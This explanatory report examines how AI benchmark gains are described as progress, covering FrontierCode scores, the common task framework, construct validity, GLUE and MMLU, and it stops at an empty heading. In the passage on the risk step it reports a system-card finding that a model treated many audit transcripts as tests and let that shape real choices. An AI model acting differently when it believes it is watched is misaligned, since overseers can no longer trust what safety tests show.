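# How capability gains get described as progress in AI research discourse

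## What is claimed when a capability gain is called progress

AI researchers compare systems mainly by giving them the same tests. When a new system scores higher than older ones, its makers, journalists covering it and scientists citing it often call the result progress. The word can mean that AI systems can now do something they could not do before, or that things have got better. The second claim requires more evidence than a test score provides. Much of the argument over AI's achievements is about how much more evidence is needed and who has to provide it.

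### Benchmarks, capability and progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues, 2023) breaks a benchmark down into a task format, a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, and a metric. In a reading test, for example, the format might be a passage followed by a question, the dataset a few thousand passages and questions with their correct answers, and the metric the percentage of a system's answers that match the correct ones. Since every system faces the same tasks under the same rule, anyone can rank the results. The best score so far is called the state of the art. Taken literally, a company's announcement of a new state of the art means that its system ranks first on a benchmark.

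Capability means what an AI system can do, whether or not doing it is good for anyone. Writing a spam filter is a capability, and so is writing a fraudulent email that gets past the filter. A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do. People usually infer a gain from a higher score, since nobody observes it directly.

A progress claim presents a capability gain as an improvement, either explicitly or through word choice. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a post by the company behind the AI coding agent Devin, opens with the explicit claim that recent progress in AI "has made software engineers dramatically more productive". A phrase like "sets a new bar" also implies improvement but commits the writer to less. Such claims often rest on benchmarks, as Subramonian and colleagues note of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

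The word "progress" does not always imply approval. A doctor can chart the progress of a disease, and a researcher who reports progress on theorem proving may mean only that the scores went up. But the same sentence can also make a very large claim, and readers often can't tell from the sentence alone which one the writer meant.

### Three steps from a score to an improvement

The claim of progress can be split into three inferences. One is the measurement step, which infers greater capability from a higher score. It fails if the answers leaked into the system's training data, if the grading accepts bad work, or if the test covers less than its name suggests. The last is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

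The benefit step is the inference from a greater capability to a benefit for someone. A real capability can benefit nobody if it costs too much to use, or if people must spend the hours it saves checking its output.

The risk step is the inference from a benefit to an overall improvement, once harms and risks are counted. The usual problem with this inference is that one capability has several uses, or that one group benefits while another bears the danger.

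This report introduces this division to sort the debate. People who argue about AI progress do not generally use it, and its steps sometimes overlap. For instance, if a test designer includes users' wishes in the grading, the measurement already covers part of the benefit step.

### An example: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits the new models with "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences", above a table of scores. In the top row, FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 45.5% for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%.

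FrontierCode is Cognition's test of whether the people who maintain an open-source software project would merge AI-written code (adopt it into the project). *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the first version. More than 20 maintainers drew tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and wrote down the criteria by which they would accept or refuse a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Otherwise, it receives a weighted score across all the criteria. Automated tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Each model runs five times at every effort setting (how much computation it spends on a task), and Cognition publishes the average from its best setting.

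One task from that post, which illustrates the standard, required the model to route all of a program's warning messages through a single new function. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, sent the first line of each long warning through the function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could have split the warnings in two. A human reviewer might well object to that, though another might have let it pass.

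The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Solutions that fail the blockers score zero and the rest score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have cleared the blockers. If those attempts earned 80% of the marks on average, the share that cleared them would be about 61%. Maintainers set the criteria in advance and software applied them, so maintainers didn't review each of the model's changes themselves.

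The score shows that Fable 5.2 earned more marks on Cognition's tasks, under Cognition's grading, than the four models beside it in the table. Calling it "better at coding" also assumes that the grading is sound and that the tasks resemble coding work in general. The grading has decent support. The task writers tested their own criteria by trying to pass with wrong solutions, as a lazy programmer might, and Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description from outside the company, confirms that graders use tests withheld from the model.

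Cognition also has a stake in the result. *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) advertised the company's own coding model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. But when Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark the following month, SWE-2's score fell to 23.9%, which one would hardly expect from a test that favored its maker.

That drop shows that a score means little apart from its test. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between the same two versions because Cognition had added 43% more blocking criteria and chosen tasks whose reference solutions touch 67% more files, not because the model had got worse.

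The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. Fable 5.2 is 16.7 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5. The larger gap is strong evidence of a capability gain between two generations of one model. The smaller gap is weaker evidence, since on a test of this kind (the first version had 150 tasks) it may partly reflect which tasks the designers happened to pick. The comparison with Google's model is looser still, because Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at a setting called Xhigh. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews new models, reports similar unevenness across the whole set of tests, with minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large ones on others.

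Calling a real capability gain a benefit adds the claim that some user is better off, which depends partly on price. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, takes the costs from Anthropic's system card, the test report that a company publishes with a model. At the High setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task. Opus 5.5 reached nearly the same score at its maximum setting but cost $12.82 per task, even though its list price is half as high. At its own maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at Xhigh. A firm could therefore save money with Fable 5.2 or waste a good deal of it, depending on the setting.

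Beyond price, the evidence of benefit is mostly testimony. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished projects in days that the team had been working on for weeks with other models. Anthropic also relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had overhauled a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. These reports may well be true, but Anthropic selected them, and nobody collects similar reports from projects that went badly.

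Franzen points to two things engineering teams could measure themselves: how long a change takes to get through review, and how often a person has to redirect the model. Comparing these figures for teams with and without the model would give far better evidence of a benefit than a benchmark score can. The benefit may also be narrow, since Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and Mowshowitz expects no noticeable difference between the two models for most purposes.

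Whether the release is an improvement overall also depends on what else the model can do. Anthropic says on the product page that making such a capable model generally available "comes with risks", and names wide-reaching cyberattacks and biological weapons. It offers the same underlying model as Fable, which has safeguards that pass many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, and as Mythos, which is for vetted users. On CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. So the model behind the product that writes better patches is also better at this kind of security work. Both defenders and attackers can use that skill, and the score doesn't show who will gain more from it.

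The risk step therefore needs estimates of how likely misuse is, how well safeguards work and how bad a failure would be, and then a judgment about how much danger a given benefit is worth. Some of the evidence comes from safety tests, which have their own measurement problems. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36%. Good behavior in tests is less reassuring when a model acts on the belief that it is being tested, though cheema complains that Anthropic does not say how much the behavior changes or in which direction.

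Estimates of risk can also change for reasons that have little to do with capability scores. In the system card for the preceding generation, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

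### Four ways to study the wording

No one can tell from one announcement how common such wording is, whether it attracts money and attention, or how readers interpret it. Researchers have investigated these questions with four kinds of study, which differ a lot in what they can establish.

In hand annotation, people read texts and label them according to a written scheme, for example by marking whether an abstract presents a score as a benefit to society. Subramonian and colleagues did a light version of this when they read the papers that introduced popular language benchmarks and noted which abilities the papers' authors claimed to test. Even benchmarks for the same task, they found, often came with different lists. Annotators can catch an implied claim that a computer would miss, but they may disagree, so careful studies report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

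κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each find a progress claim in 80 of 100 abstracts and agree on 86 of the 100. The expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.56, which is much weaker agreement than 86% suggests. A high kappa shows only that the annotators read the texts alike. They can share a mistake, and their labels do not show whether a claim is true or what other readers take from it.

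Word counts are less subtle but can cover far more text. A program searches thousands or millions of texts for words on a fixed list, such as "groundbreaking", so researchers can track their use over decades. But a simple count ignores context, so it treats "groundbreaking" and "hardly groundbreaking" alike. It also misses "sets a new bar" unless that phrase is on the list. For this reason, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a more elaborate computer analysis in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They grouped millions of newspaper articles and social media posts into topics with a method that keeps more of the words' meaning, then interviewed 57 AI professionals about what the topics meant to them. One of the three main debates they identified is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

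Citation analysis traces references between documents. It can show which benchmarks and papers attract attention, and whether papers with a certain style of wording are cited more. It is less able to show why, because researchers cite work to use it, to criticize it or out of habit, and a paper with bold wording may also have better results.

Only survey experiments test cause and effect directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a text, such as one that gives only the figures 49.1% and 32.4% and another that adds "sets a new bar", and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference in the average answers beyond sampling error comes from the wording. This suits the study of framing, which means selecting and wording facts to suggest one interpretation or evaluation. A single such experiment does not show whether the effect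 lasts a week, persists when people also see competing messages, or changes what they do.

### Five positions

Defenders of the usual wording say that capability gains are real and bring large benefits, and that "progress" is the right name for them. Critics of how gains are measured answer that benchmark names and scores imply more than the tests show. Others object that a small community of researchers and companies has decided what counts as better, using values that many of the people affected may not share. People worried about dangerous AI argue that a gain can be real and useful and still make the world less safe. Some researchers think the critics have overcorrected and now describe AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows.

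These positions overlap more than their holders sometimes admit. Someone who fears powerful AI has good reason to object when others call it weak, and it is possible to distrust benchmarks and still believe the systems are useful.

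## The case that capability gains are progress

Researchers who call capability gains progress can point to a time when their field struggled to show any. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter attacking speech recognition research. He wrote that the field attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In his view, its engineers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything they could build on: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." The usual defense of AI's progress claims begins with how funders and researchers answered that letter.

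### A shared test as the answer to Pierce

*Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, describes what followed Pierce's letter. Pierce had already chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. After the letter, most American companies and universities avoided speech recognition or kept to very small problems, such as isolated words from a short list spoken by one known speaker. Jelinek's group at IBM was an exception. It compared algorithms on fixed datasets using an automatically calculated score, which made each attempt an experiment in Pierce's sense.

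In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had all the participating groups compete on the same task with the same data and the same automatic score. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarks, the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the evaluations as a neutral body, so funders no longer had to rely on the engineers' own accounts. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But before long they were testing their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined without DARPA money.

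This arrangement is now called the common task framework. Liberman credits it with providing proof of gradual progress, which justified decades of steady funding even though no hugely popular product had appeared. By 2010, a very large number of small improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation good enough for many uses, without any major breakthrough.

The statistician David Donoho went further, concluding that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are "essentially those fields where CTF [the common task framework] has been applied systematically" (quoted in Campolo 2025, *State-of-the-Art*). This is hard to test because tasks with clear right answers and plenty of data suit both the framework and machine learning, so the framework and success would appear together even if the framework added little. The years before and after 1986 offer a rough comparison,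 but computers also became enormously faster over the same period. Donoho's claim is plausible as a description of what successful fields had in common, but weaker as an explanation of why they succeeded.

### How one score settles an argument

Orr and Kang describe an older case that shows the mechanism at a small scale. Around 1960, several laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two Bell Labs researchers, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on the new characters. Bledsoe later trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first time anyone had split a dataset this way.

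Each part of the arrangement rules out one way to get a misleading result. When all teams use the same public data, none can owe its lead to easier examples. A system can't score well by memorizing the answers if the test examples are hidden, or at least kept out of training. And if everyone agrees on one score beforehand, no team can pick whichever measure makes its own system look best. The losing teams can then copy the winner's method and build on it, which Pierce had said the field could not do.

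The statistics behind this are simple. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of what test scores can support, write the error that researchers measure as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is one of n test inputs, yᵢ is its correct output, and ℓ is the penalty for an answer, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty on an endless supply of new examples from the same source. The measured error is a good estimate of it if the test examples played no part in building the system, are independent draws from that source, and are numerous enough. For a system that gets 10% of examples wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is about 2.4 percentage points with 150 test examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

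Large shared tests matter because most improvements are tiny. Suppose a new trick removes 2% of a system's remaining errors. At an error rate of 10%, that is 20 fewer mistakes in 10,000 examples, too few for anyone to notice by trying the system out. But a hundred such tricks in succession remove about 87% of the errors. Pierce had remarked that nobody attracts thoughtlessly given money by promising to cut the cost of soap by 10%, but with a common task, researchers could build careers on even smaller gains.

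### Hardt's defense of benchmarks

In the 2024 conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt called benchmarks the keystone that holds the machine learning community together. Hardt's later essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, is an unusual defense because it first grants nearly everything the critics say. Benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, perpetuate biases and depend on poorly paid annotators. "All of this is true," Hardt writes. But Hardt argues that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks in some sense worked.

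On its own, this argument depends on the premise that there was progress, which a skeptic would dispute. Hardt's evidence about rankings is more useful. Statistics textbooks advised researchers to lock the test set away and use it sparingly, but researchers put it online and tuned their systems against it for years. More than 15,000 papers evaluated systems on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. If researchers had only been fitting their systems to the quirks of one test, the ranking of the systems should have changed on another test, but it mostly stayed the same.

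ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, is the case with the best evidence. In its annual competition, systems had to name the object in a photograph, choosing among 1,000 classes, and were right if the correct label was among their five guesses. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when a team later rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. Six important learning algorithms trained from scratch on ImageNot showed gains similar to those on ImageNet.

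The 2015 systems also classify other photographs better than the 2010 systems do, although the 3.57% error rate does not carry over to those photographs. Benchmark scores for image classification in the 2010s are therefore good evidence of how systems rank against each other.

Today's language models are a harder case, as Hardt acknowledges. They train on huge crawls of the web, so one model may have trained on material close to the test while another hasn't. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing, which helps with comparisons but differs from how companies usually produce the scores in their announcements. In benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the strong ones. The good record of ImageNet rankings therefore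 doesn't automatically extend to a table in a 2026 release announcement.

### Capability as a means to many ends

Even a perfectly reliable ranking shows only that one system is better at a task than another. Most defenders argue that such an improvement is good because capability is generally useful. People want very different things, but they can get much of what they want more easily if skilled work is cheap and plentiful. A more capable system therefore helps with many ends, including ones that nobody had in mind when building or testing it. On this view, demanding a list of benefits for each capability gain would be as odd as demanding one for each improvement in literacy.

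Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument its best-known form in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He also discusses what can limit the benefits of additional intelligence, including slow experiments, missing data, and slow-moving laws and institutions. Identifying these limits strengthens the argument by showing where a capability gain should help most, and it also makes the argument easier to check. If patients are waiting on clinical trials, a model that proposes twice as many drugs may do little for them until trials speed up.

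OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the same idea more modestly, as a wish to give scientists "tools that accelerate discovery", and cites free access to ChatGPT for 100,000 of them. Liberman made a similar point about language technology in 2010, comparing its algorithms to the microscope and the telescope. The microscope is a good comparison for the defender because it turned out to have many uses that nobody could have predicted.

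At least one benchmark has clearly led to a scientific tool of this kind. Since 1994, biologists have run a recurring competition to predict the shapes of proteins. The model that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis developed with colleagues at Google DeepMind far outperformed all earlier methods in this competition, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the prize the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

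The Netflix Prize went the other way. In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented out DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It released 100 million ratings and kept a private test set. A team reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize and, as Orr and Kang recount, never put the winning system into service. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company was moving to streaming, where it could see what people actually watched. The measurement was sound by any reasonable standard, and the winning system brought Netflix's customers no benefit. (The methods may have been useful elsewhere, of course, which is just what the argument from general usefulness predicts and also what makes it difficult to refute.)

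### Mathematics and software proofs in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company described the release as an effort "to push the frontier of human knowledge", according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These results avoid the worst problem of exam-like benchmarks, because an open problem has no answer key that could have leaked into the training data.

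The numbers behind the release are also better than most. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% of them led to something worth posting. Each result took, on average, as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Knowing the number of attempts lets a reader distinguish a model that succeeds often from one that succeeds rarely but tries many times. A success rate of about 9% is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open.

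Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, some of the results without a Lean version could have issues. Readers have to find the mistakes in those papers themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that is only the share that failed within a day, so the true error rate could be higher. It would have to be far higher to undo the capability gain. The episode also shows a drawback of accumulation, since work that builds on earlier work inherits its mistakes.

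For mathematicians, a new theorem is a benefit in itself, and a useful one if others build on it. OpenAI says its model's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. Benefits outside mathematics are still mostly a forecast. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), written about an earlier set of OpenAI results, says that such mathematical ability "could accelerate discoveries in medicine, engineering and other math-dependent fields".

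The release also differs from a common task because outsiders can read the papers but can't run the model. A week earlier, a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. The panel warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", as Constantin reports, and asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Mathematicians had already set out broader worries in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. These worries include the reliability of automatically generated results and who should get credit for them, according to the London Mathematical Society's notice. None of this makes the theorems less true, but a private model keeps out the newcomers that Liberman credited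 the common task with letting in, at least until OpenAI releases it.

A second result from October is closer to everyday use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that it found. For comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4. Anyone who installs one of the libraries can benefit. However, each proof covers only the property it states. For one RISC-V library, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This doesn't prove that the library is secure overall, but it establishes far more than ordinary testing can.

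### Campolo's objection: a ranking without a goal

Campolo, who studies the culture of machine learning at Durham University, asks what kind of progress a series of top scores is, rather than whether the scores are valid. In the 18th century, writers on navigation spoke of "the present state of the art". The word "present" has since been dropped, but the phrase still refers to the present. When systems approach the maximum score on a test, researchers design a harder one and the series of new leaders resumes. The state of the art is then a succession of present states, with no final goal to give it meaning.

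Campolo suggests two reasons why researchers find this satisfying. The first is that benchmarks reduce conflict in the field. Researchers who disagree about theory can agree on a number, so they set the dispute aside and work on raising it, which may also narrow the methods they try. The second is that researchers expect the next years to bring the same sort of gains as the last ones, a vision of the future that Campolo calls "paradoxically conservative". The quick feedback is also attractive in itself. In a 2015 lecture that Campolo quotes, Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it addictive.

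This is a serious objection to claims of progress. If researchers replace every test they have nearly solved, they can report new best scores indefinitely, whether or not they are getting closer to anything people want.

A defender can reply that a field can improve without having a final goal. Medicine has no final goal either, and few people doubt that it has improved. The historian Thomas Kuhn, from whom Campolo takes the idea of "normal science", held that science progresses away from its earlier state rather than toward a fixed end. Rankings also allow more comparison over time than Campolo's description implies. Error rates on the same ImageNet task fell for years, and when a test does change, researchers can run old systems on the new version. That is how one can tell that Opus 5.5 scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 because the test was harder.

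The mathematics results are an even better reply. People had posed those problems for their own reasons before the model existed, and a correct proof isn't superseded by a stronger model. Speech recognition also had a goal outside the field, since people wanted machines that could take dictation. Campolo's objection is therefore much stronger against a record score on a test that nobody outside the field cares about than against a theorem or a working dictation program.

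The reply leaves one part of the objection unanswered. As Campolo points out, scores cannot explain why a community chose a particular benchmark. If improvement only needs a direction, somebody still has to pick it, and anyone who defends capability gains as progress has to justify that choice with something other than the scores.

### What the case needs at each step

The measurement step of the case requires less than companies usually claim. A score of 49.1% need not mean anything outside its test, as long as the better system stays ahead on other reasonable tests of the same ability and the tests capture the essentials of the task they are named after. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these as separate conditions because checking the first is mainly a matter of running more tests, while checking the second means thinking about what a term like "image classification" includes. Neither condition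 is necessary for machine-checked proofs, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one and the claim is only about what Claude or OpenAI's model proved. Inferring from such proofs that a model is "better at mathematics" does require both.

The benefit step requires that a lack of skilled work holds people back, and that they can get and afford the system. Software verification meets the first requirement well, since the main obstacle was the cost of expert labor. Drug development meets it only in part. The argument from general usefulness also has to hold on average rather than in every case, so neither a counterexample like the Netflix Prize nor a supporting example like a Nobel Prize can settle it alone. Its defenders would need to follow a broad sample of capability gains, including ones that companies had no reason to advertise, and count how many reached users.

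The risk step is the most demanding. Before anyone uses a system's scores to make decisions, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the decision rule reflect what is actually valuable, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful effects on the system as a whole. A progress claim about a general-purpose model needs something similar on a larger scale. A model that is useful for many purposes is also useful for harmful ones, so a defender has to show that the good uses outweigh the harmful ones. The common task framework contributes almost nothing to that. Wayne designed it to show funders whether speech recognition was improving, when the main danger was wasting their money.

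## The objection that names and scores claim more than the tests show

Ten years before Wayne's shared speech tests, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that AI researchers were fooling themselves with names. He wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Paine (2009), in a piece of the same title, summarizes McDermott as urging researchers to give up mistakes caused by sloppy thinking if they wanted AI to stay credible.

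McDermott criticized the use of hopeful names in programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". One example was calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. Anyone who read the code, including the programmer, might then believe that the program understood something, although nobody had shown that it did. McDermott wrote that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and suggested calling the loop G0034 instead. To persuade people that G0034 did some part of understanding, the programmer would need evidence from what the program did.

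In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) applied this objection to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test, as with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. When systems outscored people (typically crowd workers hired online) on such tests, the press ran headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell objected that the tests covered very limited versions of these skills. On many of them, a system could also do well by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the data that lead to the right answer without the skill.

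Mitchell added that AI systems in 2021 were still far from the human abilities that the benchmarks were named after. Much has changed since, but the objection to the names doesn't depend on that judgment. Even if a system could read as well as any person, its score on a particular dataset could still be poor evidence of that ability.

### From narrow tasks to "general" ability

This problem hardly arose with the early shared tests. A speech recognition test, for example, consisted of recorded speech that a system had to recognize. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that later researchers kept the common task framework but applied it to much vaguer goals, such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain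 everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

ImageNet is one of their two main cases. Its designers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. This is compatible with the stable ImageNet rankings that Hardt cites in defense of benchmarks, because a ranking can stay the same on new photographs of similar things and still be weak evidence of how models perform on street scenes in Mumbai.

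The other case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its designers collected 30 task proposals from colleagues, then discarded some because of licensing problems or awkward formats, or because existing systems already did too well on them. Raji and colleagues object that someone who wanted to measure language understanding would start from a theory of what it involves. The remaining tasks leave out pragmatics, for instance, which is how context changes what a speaker means.

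Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as studying a system's errors or writing test items that target specific weaknesses.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that no set of benchmarks with specific problems and known answers can demonstrate general intelligence, and that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring intelligence from correct answers. The second claim is too strong. A fever is useful evidence of infection even though it can have other causes, and it becomes stronger evidence as doctors rule those causes out. Benchmark scores can be evidence in the same way, so the useful question is how strongly a given score supports a given claim.

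### Construct validity and the case of GLUE

Psychologists have dealt with this question since the 1950s, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, hence the term construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, list several kinds of evidence for it:

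- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct.
- Ecological and predictive validity: the scores are relevant to real settings and predict later performance.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not agree equally well with tests of different constructs.

A test is valid only for a particular claim. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of math word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions. They ask for more clarity when researchers interpret the same scores more broadly, as a measure of "logical reasoning".

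The name and score of GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, can suggest more than its tasks test. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes nine tasks, all in English and all about single sentences or pairs of sentences. In one, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In another, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in a third, whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In four others, it judges whether one sentence follows from, or answers, another. None of the tasks requires a system to follow a conversation, read a long document or write anything.

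Some of the tasks also differ more from their source than they appear to. One began as a test of whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues converted it into pairs of sentences, where the system decides whether the second follows from the first. It does not in 65% of the test pairs, so a program that always answers "no" scores 65%. Wang and colleagues reported this imbalance and warned that scores on the converted task do not correspond systematically to scores on the original.

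The overall score is the average of the nine task scores. Each task counts equally, though some scores are percentages of correct answers and others are correlation coefficients. The pronoun task has 146 test examples and the Quora task has 391,000. If a system gets 13 more pronoun examples right, its overall score rises by about one point (13/146 is 8.9%, and a ninth of that is 1.0%). On the Quora task, the same rise would take about 35,000 more correct answers, a difference in weighting that nothing in the idea of language understanding justifies.

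GLUE's designers meant something narrower by "general": a single system that could handle several tasks and use what it learned from one on another. Raji and colleagues accept that this is a definite kind of generality and that a benchmark can in principle test for it. The original paper also made modest claims about its results, concluding from the low scores that the field needed better systems. The larger claims came as scores rose. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

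### Massive Multitask Language Understanding

Benchmark designers noticed the problem too. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) pointed out that systems had passed human scores on GLUE within a year but remained well below people at understanding language as a whole. They concluded that the tests must be missing important parts of language understanding, which is an argument about construct validity. As a remedy, they proposed a new benchmark, usually called MMLU.

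"Massive" and "multitask" fairly describe MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for professional exams. "Language understanding" is harder to defend. Every question is multiple choice with four options. One gives blood test results after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged vessel explains them. Another asks whether an encyclopedia salesman injured by an explosive charge buried in a driveway can recover damages.

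A person can understand every word of these questions without knowing the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues report that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, when guessing gives 25%. Those workers scored low because they knew little medicine and law, not because they barely understood language.

The opposite can also happen, because a system may answer from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluation, notes that many MMLU items, particularly in subjects such as management and philosophy, require only recall of a definition or fact. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI model they tested, could complete a statement of the order of operations in arithmetic but did not apply the rule when it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

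"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert performance at 89.8%. The estimate uses the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the underlying exams where these were available, and educated guesses elsewhere. By early 2025 the best models scored over 90%, so they answered exam questions about as well as very good candidates in each subject. That is impressive enough without the word "understanding". The first sentence of the paper's abstract has a better name for what the test measures, "multitask accuracy".

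### Humanity's Last Exam

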